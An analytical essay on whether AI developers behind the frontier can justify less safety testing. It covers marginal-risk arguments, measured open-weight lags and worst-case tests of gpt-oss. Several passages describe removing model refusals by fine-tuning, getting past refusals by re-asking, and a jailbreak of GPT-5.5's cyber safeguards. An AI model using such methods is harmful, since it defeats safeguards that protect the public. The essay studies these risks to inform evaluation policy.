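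If every developer compared its model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do in 2023, the cumulative increase would be visible. The Forum objects that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to keep to it without industry-wide or international rules. A fixed baseline also ignores changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. The Forum suggests that developers could commit to safeguards at least as strict as those already common in the industry, and share enough information for others to check. This would discourage a developer from falling below its peers, but it would not help if the whole industry's standard were too low.

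Some critics object on principle to judging a model by its marginal risk. If a laboratory handles dangerous viruses so carelessly that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, its conduct does not become acceptable because an equally careless laboratory operates nearby. These critics think that developers should coordinate to avoid unacceptable risks, and that coordination is harder when every developer can use the same excuse.

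The laboratory comparison works best for accidents. Two careless laboratories create nearly twice the risk of one, because each can have its own leak. In the misuse argument, the same attacker chooses between models, so a second model may add much less risk than the first. A simplified calculation about AI that escapes human control shows how large the difference can be, and similar arithmetic applies when an attacker needs only one dangerous model.

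Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system decides the outcome, and it has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance that all three developers fail to build one is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.2%. Multiplying by the 90% chance that the first system is unsafe gives an 89.28% chance of catastrophe. The same calculation gives 72% for one developer and 86.4% for two.

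| Number of developers | Chance that at least one builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 percentage points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 percentage points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 percentage points |

The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, so dividing the total risk equally among the three would greatly overstate what it adds.

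But any of the three developers can regard itself as the third and correctly say that if it alone stopped, the risk would fall by only 2.88 points. These contributions total 8.64 points, which leaves more than 80 points of risk for which no developer would be accountable, even though the whole risk would disappear if all three stopped. Marginal risk can correctly describe the effect of one company's decision and still be a poor guide for an industry or a regulator.

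The effect nearly disappears when the individual risks are small. If each of three developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 2.97%. The third developer adds about 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly one-third of the total. The laboratory comparison also involves small individual risks. If the risks are linked, for example because all three developers use similar methods, the third adds less.

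Courts have faced the same problem with harms that have several causes. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mining company could truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure at its mine. Some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable. The brief does not work out how such rules would apply to AI developers, but a developer that removes safeguards because a competitor has done so may find it hard to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable.

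Defenders of the large developers reply that few of these developers justify building advanced AI by claiming that they add little risk. The developers say they take part because they expect to improve the outcome. That may describe their motives accurately, but it does not help a follower that argues it should test less because its model adds almost no risk.

### From weaker safeguards to less testing

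The competitor clauses concern safeguards, security and the level of danger that a developer assigns to a model. None of the clauses that Williams and colleagues quote lets a developer skip its tests. OpenAI, for example, would need tests to use its clause, both to know that its own model has reached a threshold and to compare its safeguards with the other developer's.

A weaker model's small marginal risk justifies less testing only if its developer knows, before running the tests, that the model gives no extra help in any dangerous field. The developer must also be confident that no plausible test result would change its decisions.

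The first claim is hard to support because a developer cannot easily know its model is behind without measuring the model's capabilities. A general ranking can mislead, as with GLM-5.3, because a model can trail overall and still compete with the leaders in the one field its developer trained it for.

GLM-5.3 also counts against the second claim. Axios reported that Z.ai delayed the release of the weights by two weeks because of the model's cyber ability, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. The delay was short, but it shows that a follower can have reason to change its plans. A developer also has options between full release and no release. It can keep the weights private, add classifiers or limit access to certain users, and the right choice depends on what the model can do.

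A developer could instead do less capability testing if it treats its model as dangerous and applies strong safeguards from the start, because it then has less need to know exactly how capable the model is. AI Lab Watch describes xAI's biology and chemistry tests for Grok 4 as low-effort, but says this hardly matters because xAI relied on its safeguards rather than on a claim that the model was weak. A developer that relies on safeguards has to test them thoroughly by having people attack them, which xAI did not report doing. A developer that publishes its weights cannot use this approach, since users can remove the safeguards.

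Stein-Perlman also thinks tests can be useful even when their immediate results matter little, because they indicate whether a company is able and willing to run good evaluations when its models become more dangerous. A developer behind the frontier that skips these tests now would have to hire testers and learn the methods later, possibly in the few weeks before releasing a model that needs them.

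The argument still supports a limited exemption for hosted models. Suppose a developer runs automated tests in biology, chemistry and cyber, and its model scores clearly below an open-weight model that attackers can easily find and run without safeguards. If red-teamers also find the hosted model's filters hard to get past, a human trial like the one described earlier would probably not change the decision to release. But if the model did unusually well in one field, the developer would have to investigate that field properly, however far behind the model was in the others.

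## How quickly followers reach today's frontier

A follower's new model is weaker than the leader's current model, but it may be as strong as the one the leader had a few months earlier. If that earlier model could help someone build a weapon, the follower's may be able to as well. How much reassurance the lag offers therefore depends on its length and on what the leader's model could do that long ago.

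### How capabilities spread

The cost of training a model to a given standard falls over time. For example, training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

Better chips increase the computation a dollar buys, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. The computation that a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years, while the computation needed for the photograph task halved about every nine months. Together, these rates halve the cost of a given level of performance roughly every six and a half months. At that pace, matching the performance of a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $28 million in a year and $8 million in two. Language models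 may improve at a different rate.

As training gets cheaper, more developers can afford to reach any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and each developer gets a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect. Suppose a dangerous capability appears at a certain level of performance. The developer with the largest budget reaches it first, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual can afford it too. By then the leader has a more capable model, so followers can keep acquiring dangerous capabilities without ever catching up.

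Rising budgets can widen the gap between leading developers and their followers. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, and few others could increase their spending so fast. The gap narrows when performance nears a ceiling, because the leader can barely improve while others catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left almost no room for improvement. A model's usefulness for some kinds of misuse may have a similar ceiling. Once a model explains a laboratory procedure to a beginner as well as any teacher could, a stronger model may not help that beginner much more.

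A recent pair of models suggests how fast the access effect can work. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, nearly seven times the 9.7 × 10^24 for V4 Pro. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, but if it is roughly right, the computation needed fell much faster than it did for labelling photographs. DeepSeek's own algorithms may not fully explain the drop, because followers can also learn from the leaders.

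Followers can learn from published research, though leaders now reveal less. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that such advances spread mainly when employees change companies, and sometimes through leaks or independent rediscovery. Some followers still publish their methods, which other developers can build on. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes DeepSeek's statement that on very long inputs its smaller V4 model needs only 10% of the computation its predecessor used for each token (a short piece of text).

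A follower can also train its model on a stronger one's outputs, which is called distillation. This requires enough access to ask the stronger model many questions, but no secret methods or stolen files. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of running "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American models. He said the US had evidence, but the newsletter does not describe it.

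Stealing a model's weights would remove the lag altogether. The thief would have the model without the classifiers the developer runs on its own servers, and possibly before the developer has released it. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Publishing the weights spreads a capability just as quickly, and nobody can reverse it.

### Measured lags

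Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it compared the best open-weight model with earlier leading models and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. This standard is lenient, because Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in just 5% of repeated estimates that allowed for random error. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

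Whether a model has caught up can depend on the standard used. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old, had scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 had not caught up with it on the strict standard, but may have on the lenient one, because the uncertainty in each score is larger than the difference between them.

Epoch earlier estimated the lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, but individual models sometimes took much longer to catch up. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Meta's open-weight Llama-3-405B matched GPT-4 only after more than a year. OpenAI then introduced models that reason step by step before answering, and DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open-weight model of that kind, arrived four months later.

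DeepSeek estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that V4 was about three to six months behind the leaders, based on standard reasoning benchmarks where it beat GPT-5.2 but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4. CAISI measured a lag of about eight months, using a set of benchmarks it had committed to in advance that covered cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked only about two months behind, a smaller lag than the company's own estimate.

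A lag of eight months can go with a large difference in ability. CAISI estimates each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ, from the full record of successes and failures. A model's chance of success on a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises with ability. On CAISI's reporting scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task were about 12 times as high. On a task that V4 solves 20% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 76% of the time.

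These figures describe general ability, but AISI's July 2026 study measured skills that matter for cyberattacks. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, in areas such as finding software flaws and attacking websites. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally required a specialist with at least ten years in the field. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

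AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 had, which put it almost seven months behind. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier when it came out. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such simulations, and they do not include defenders who respond to an attack. AISI had earlier found lags of 6 to 10 months in similar tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

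The gap in cyber skills may not keep narrowing. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances AISI had seen, and AISI says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later test by AISI and CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 to become the strongest open-weight model on offensive cyber tasks but was still far behind the leading American models. The Decoder offers distillation as a possible explanation. A follower trained on a stronger model's outputs may learn less about writing exploits if that model's safeguards block demonstrations of it.

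The general trend is also disputed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* argues that the gap may be widening and that V4 provides no evidence that Chinese companies are catching up.

There is less evidence for biology. SecureBio puts the lead of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, over open-weight models at around four months. This equals Epoch's figure for general capability, so it may not be a separate measurement for biology. A new SecureBio dashboard includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as Epoch's index and could support a separate estimate for biology.

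Until then, the dates when leading models passed certain levels give a rough guide. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models first outperformed PhD biologists on its open-ended questions at the beginning of 2024. Any follower less than two years behind in biology would have reached that level by early 2026. The frontier has since moved much further. SecureBio found that two models, first Gemini 3.1 Pro and then GPT-5.5, outscored every expert who took its virology test. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, so if biology followed the general lag of four to eight months, an open-weight model would also outscore every expert between June and October 2026.

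### Why the estimates differ

The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement over V4. CAISI found V4 within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics competitions, but both models scored 96% or more, so there was little room for a difference. On CAISI's set of difficult hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and V4 an estimated 32%. On a private software test, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 44%. An average that included many easy mathematics tests would make V4 look much closer to the frontier than it is at hacking.

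Developers can also prepare their models for well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch says its estimate may be too low for the same reason.

The lag also varies with the length of the tasks tested. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives a lag of four months on Artificial Analysis's general index and up to eight months on METR's measure, the length of task that a model completes half the time. AISI suggests that followers may have optimised their models for the benchmarks in the general index, or that open models may struggle more with long tasks. The second explanation would fit the cyber results, in which GLM-5.2 was further behind on the 32-step attack than on narrow tasks. Lags vary in harmless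 fields too, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports one of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

Other errors can make the gap look too wide. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

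| Source | Models compared | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 on the strict standard |
| AISI | Open models up to late 2025 | General index | 4 months |
| AISI | Open models up to late 2025 | Length of task | Up to 8 months |
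| DeepSeek | V4, April 2026 | Standard reasoning benchmarks | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | V4, April 2026 | Benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
| AISI | Open-weight models, January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |

Even an accurate lag can mislead, because it measures how long ago the leaders were at the follower's level rather than how far ahead they are now. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index after 3.4 months. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Epoch notes that leaders do not always release their strongest models, so they may be even further ahead.

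A lag in months also doesn't measure differences in price. One long attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts could make up for a low success rate, but they would not help with a step that V4 Pro can never complete.

In a specialised field, there may be no lag, as with the university's biology model described earlier. Such models can need little computation to train. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, needed about a thousandth of the training computation of GPT-3, a general model from the same year.

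### A follower that never has to test

The earlier example, on a made-up scale, showed that a developer can stay far enough behind the leader never to need a full test. We can use measured lags to work out how far behind is enough. Suppose a rule exempts any model more than 3 points behind the best one on Epoch's index. Suppose also that the frontier gains 15 points a year, close to its recent pace, and that a follower always trails by four months, which puts it 5 points behind. Finally, suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 165.

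| Date | Leader | Follower | Gap | Follower past 165? | Must the follower test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 160 | 155 | 5 | No | No |
| 1 May | 165 | 160 | 5 | No | No |
| 1 September | 170 | 165 | 5 | Yes | No |
| 1 January, a year later | 175 | 170 | 5 | Yes | No |

The leader reaches the danger level in May, and the follower reaches it in September but remains exempt.

The same holds for any danger level. Let F(t) be the leader's score at time t, g the number of points the frontier gains each year, and L the follower's lag in years. The follower's score is F(t − L) = F(t) − gL, so the gap is always gL. If the rule exempts any model more than d points behind, the follower is permanently exempt whenever gL > d, or equivalently L > d/g. But the follower still reaches any danger level T that the leader reaches, L years later. The exemption condition does not depend on T, so the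 rule exempts the follower however dangerous its model becomes.

In the example, d/g is 3/15 of a year, or 2.4 months, and any developer with a longer steady lag is exempt from testing. Raising the margin to 5 points would cover the follower that is four months behind but still exempt one that is five months behind. As progress speeds up, the same margin also exempts developers with shorter lags. If the frontier gained 30 points a year, 3 points would correspond to a lag of only 1.2 months.

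The real gap is larger than the one in the example. In early 2026, Epoch measured an average gap of 8 points between the best model and the best open-weight model, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 15 points a year, that is a little over six months, which agrees with Epoch's strict estimate. On those averages, a 3-point rule would have exempted even the strongest open-weight model.

The result is less absolute because progress is not perfectly steady. In general, the follower is exempt at time t if the leader has gained more than d points during the preceding lag (F(t) − F(t − L) > d). If the frontier stands still for four months, the follower catches up and has to test. A relative rule can therefore cover followers when progress is slow, but it exempts them after the frontier has advanced quickly, when they are about to gain the most.

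As the previous section showed, attackers can misuse the leader's stronger model only if they can get past the leader's safeguards. A defender of the rule therefore can't assume that the exemption does no harm just because that model is always available.

A fixed trigger avoids the problem. If every developer had to start testing once its model came within 5 points of the danger level, the follower in the example would start on 1 May, the day the leader crossed that level. The follower would then have four months before its own models became dangerous.

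### What a leader's tests tell everyone else

A better argument for asking less of followers is that their tests would mostly repeat what leaders had already found. If leaders meet new dangers first and test for them properly, everyone learns of each danger before followers reach it.

Pilz and colleagues support much of this reasoning. They expect the developers with the largest computing budgets to reach most dangerous capabilities first, and conclude that overseeing those developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. They want governments to require thorough tests from these developers and to arrange for the results to be shared. Society could then adapt in the time between a dangerous capability's discovery and its spread.

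Something like this happened with cyber capabilities in 2026, when advances by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompted international warnings. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to strengthen their basic security and use AI in their defences. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. For example, a defender could use a leading model to find and fix flaws that a weaker model would later have found.

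In biology, a better model may help defenders less. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Society can instead make the physical steps harder, by controlling laboratory equipment or having companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. Such measures don't depend on keeping knowledge secret, but they take time to introduce.

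Defenders may have little time to act on test results before followers catch up. If followers are four months behind, and a leader spends the first two months after a model's release testing it and publishing the results, defenders have two months left. The randomised laboratory trial described earlier took a small team more than a year, so a similar trial of a leading model would probably finish after open-weight models had caught up with it. Quick tests before release give more warning but weaker evidence about what a novice could do.

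When a leader's tests find no dangerous capabilities, they can spare followers some work, since comparing a follower's model with a stronger one already judged safe may be enough. Finding such capabilities gives followers more reason to test, because models like theirs may become dangerous within months.

Such a warning does not predict when a particular follower will reach today's frontier. If an open-weight model with similar cyber skills followed GPT-6 Astra's release by the four to seven months that AISI measured, it would arrive between January and April 2027. But AISI measured that lag on much weaker models, and Kimi K3's results suggest that followers may take longer. A follower that is unusually strong at cyber tasks could also arrive sooner.

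One model's results also don't reliably show another model's strengths, even when the same company made both. In SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, an early version of the model set a record on the virology test but scored 53.2% on questions about very rare biological knowledge. The older GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% on the questions it was willing to answer in that second test. Someone who knew only that GPT-5.5 was newer and generally stronger would have guessed wrong about the second test. Predicting a follower's results from a different company's model is even harder.

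The follower may also lack safeguards equivalent to the leader's, as SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2 showed. In SecureBio's refusal test, even the most cautious open-weight model declined fewer than half of the dangerous biology questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally declined AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Finally, any warning depends on how well the leader tests its models. Pilz and colleagues note that without rigorous tests, a developer may not discover a dangerous capability until the model is widely available. Outside checks can also fall short. AISI's experts took six hours to find a jailbreak that worked across GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer, AISI was unable to verify the final version before release. For a specialised biology model like AlphaFold, there may be no earlier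 warning, because the small team that builds it may be the first to reach that capability.

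## Why releasing weights changes what must be tested

A developer that hosts its own model can still act if its tests missed a danger. In 2026, Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It could discover this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, then used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would probably never have known.

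### What a developer gives up

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls copies that run outside its own servers. Anyone who has the file can also pass it on, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out. Many people still use open-weight models through a hosting company, often the developer itself, so some oversight remains, but anyone who wants to avoid it can download the weights.

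Releasing weights also makes later fixes unreliable. A company that hosts a model can correct a flaw for all users at once, but a fix to an open-weight model helps only if the people running it install it, as Tse and colleagues point out. An attacker who benefits from the flaw will keep the old copy. A developer can release a closed model's weights next year if the model proves safe, but it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

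A model's trained refusals are the main safeguard left after the weights are released, because they are part of the weights. However, users can remove them with further training. Saad Hossain, who led a study of such tampering, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that today's defences do not seem strong enough to guarantee that a published model stays safe once others modify it.

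A company that hosts its model can test the whole product, including its filters and monitoring, but one that publishes the weights needs to know how dangerous a capable user could make the model. Testing the model without its refusals is a start, but a user can also train it in a dangerous field or connect it to better tools. Tse and colleagues say that ordinary tests, in which someone sends prompts and reads the answers, give only a lower bound on the worst case.

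Few developers of open-weight models test this way. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation approaches suited to open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a worst-case test before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) noted in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Determined attackers would change the model first, so the OpenAI team tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could, a method it calls malicious fine-tuning.

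The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To estimate what the attacker might achieve, the team used OpenAI's own best training methods. It described those methods only in outline and did not publish the altered models.

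OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then tried to raise its skill in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether models can speed up AI research, but it left that ability out of this work because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and a little more training was unlikely to change this.

The main closed comparison model was OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Scoring below o3 would therefore be reassuring in absolute terms. Comparing gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking showed how much it would add to what anyone could already download.

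Fine-tuning easily removed the model's refusals. The altered model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. On one set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released version scored zero because it declined to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would have missed this capability.

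The table gives the results of the team's four biology tests.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down (multiple choice) | 80% | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
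| Long answers on the stages of creating a threat | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 experts with doctorates | Lower | Clearly better |

Even after the extra training, gpt-oss did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, a skill the team had specifically tried to improve. On four further biology tests run by SecureBio, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

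The extra training improved cybersecurity performance very little. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the difference could be due to chance, and it still scored below o3 on every test. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a cyber task, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general problems such as managing time badly or giving up too early.

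An attacker can also try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for someone at home searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The team concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available but did not substantially advance it. They based this conclusion on two findings. The model was weaker than another model that fell below the threshold, and similar open-weight models already existed. The first finding matters more because it would hold even if no other developer had published weights.

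However, the biology tests did not compare gpt-oss with ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's strongest product at the time, which the company was already treating as High in that field. The tests therefore showed that gpt-oss was below a safe reference point, but not how far it was from a dangerous one.

### How far the gpt-oss result can be trusted

OpenAI may have underestimated what the model could do. For its tests, it trained the model on a small dataset that left out important skills, including finding unknown flaws in real software, and gave it only simple tools. A real attacker might also retrain the model more deeply on knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI had to get the estimate right before release because it could not tighten access later, as a developer can with a hosted model.

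The team also did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so it probably underestimated what they could do and overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond them. Some measurements were uncertain by several percentage points, and most tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

Filtering the training data is one of the few protections that an attacker cannot switch off, but the study's evidence on how well it works is mixed. OpenAI had removed hazardous biological material and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data, but gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose developers had not made the same cut. Tse and colleagues cite more encouraging research in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models that developers had tried to fix after training. A filtered model can still use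 dangerous information that someone gives it or that it finds online, so a worst-case test should include web access.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. A smaller developer could copy those two steps at modest cost, and they would probably reveal much of the danger. The full exercise is harder to copy. If the smaller developer lacks OpenAI's methods, as it may, a better-equipped group could get more out of the model than the developer's own testers did. The developer therefore has good reason to bring in outside help when the cheaper test gives a result near a threshold.

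### When the comparison models change

All of the models in OpenAI's comparison now have stronger successors. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares the biological capabilities of a new model, Beam, with those of twelve open models. These include DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, but none of the three open-weight models that OpenAI used 15 months earlier. They also include gpt-oss-120b as one of the older reference points.

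The newer models are much stronger. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and that within a day it overtook Claude Fable 5 on a widely followed ranking of web-interface coding.

A developer that compares its model only with other open-weight models will find it easier to justify release each year. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that the company's coding model did no better on biological and chemical tests than gpt-oss-120b and two other open models of similar ability, and concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. The conclusion may well be correct, but it depends on the earlier decision to publish gpt-oss.

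Wallace and colleagues foresaw this version of the risk creep described earlier and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They also thought even small open-weight models might eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. A fixed reference point, such as the 2025 version of o3, would reveal such a gradual rise.

### RAND's study of open-weight models in biology

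In 2026, RAND, an American nonprofit research institute, tested how capable several open-weight models were in biology and how hard their safeguards were to remove. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. She says removing the safeguards is trivial and cheap, and that many capable actors could do it.

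OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars because it wanted to know the upper limit. Its study left open what attackers with less money could do, and RAND's finding on cost helps answer that. If removing the refusals alone is cheap, far more people can do it, and a small developer has little excuse not to try it on its own model before release.

The finding on capability is harder to interpret, because "quite comparable" could describe models that are equal in every respect or models that trail by several months. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which in theory matter more for real-world risk. An average score can therefore hide the differences that matter most to an attacker.

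Guerra calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long path. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Nobody can easily test the whole path, so researchers test parts of it. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she also said that most dangerous thresholds in biology had not yet been crossed.

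The other obstacles an attacker faces are a good reason not to treat a high score as a prediction of an attack. They are a weaker reason for a follower to test less, because they are the same whether the attacker uses a leading model or a weaker one. They also do little to protect against a developer's mistake unless governments and suppliers maintain them. In August, RAND (2026) recommended nine measures, including better screening of customers for biological materials, real-time monitoring of AI use and rapid response to outbreaks. It warned that some would take years to build and that several would lose their effect if the United States acted alone.

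Guerra adds that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow down a sophisticated state programme. Removing the safeguards therefore makes the most difference to novices, the group that most developers' biological thresholds describe, but only if someone else has modified the model and made it easy to use.

### Whether open weights should have a lower threshold

The lower threshold that Tse and colleagues proposed for open-weight models in November 2026 rests on an estimate of risk from four things:

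- the setting in which people use the model
- who might misuse it
- what it enables them to do
- how well society can withstand the harm

Publishing a model's weights makes the setting in which it is used less predictable and gives every kind of user access at once, so the same capability is more likely to be misused without anyone stopping it.

The made-up scale from earlier sections, on which help worth 100 is dangerous, illustrates the proposal. Suppose a hosted model's safeguards reduce the help a typical attacker can get by 30 points. The model could score up to 130 when tested without safeguards before that attacker got dangerous help. If its weights were public, the safeguards would no longer reduce the help, and further training might add 12 points, so the limit would be 88.

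Let T be the dangerous capability level, s the reduction in capability from safeguards that work only on the developer's servers, and u the largest gain anyone could get by modifying the model. The capability limit is T + s for a hosted model that users cannot modify and T − u for an open-weight model. The open-weight limit is lower whenever s + u is greater than zero.

The gap between a model's capability as released and after modification varies by field. For gpt-oss, the gap was close to zero in cybersecurity, because extra training barely helped. In biology, removing refusals revealed a great deal of capability, and browsing added more. A fixed adjustment for all open-weight models would be too strict for some dangers and too lenient for others, so developers would need to measure the gain from modification.

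A developer could also count the same gain twice. If it has fine-tuned its model and the model scores 95, that score already includes u, so the developer should compare it with the original threshold of 100 rather than with a limit of 88. Some margin would still make sense, because testers can underestimate the gain and nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

A lower threshold also fails if testers apply it to the model's ordinary answers. As released, gpt-oss scored zero on the threat-creation questions, so it would have passed under any threshold above zero. The threshold has to apply to a version without refusals, even though the proposal uses the term "as-released" capability. Tse and colleagues' advice on further training, described earlier, supports this.

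One objection is that the contrast with hosted models is too sharp. Guerra points out that closed models can also be tampered with, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that customers who can fine-tune a hosted model may be able to override its safeguards. For a determined attacker who can get past those safeguards, s is close to zero. A hosted model still has an advantage, because its developer may notice the attack and fix the vulnerability.

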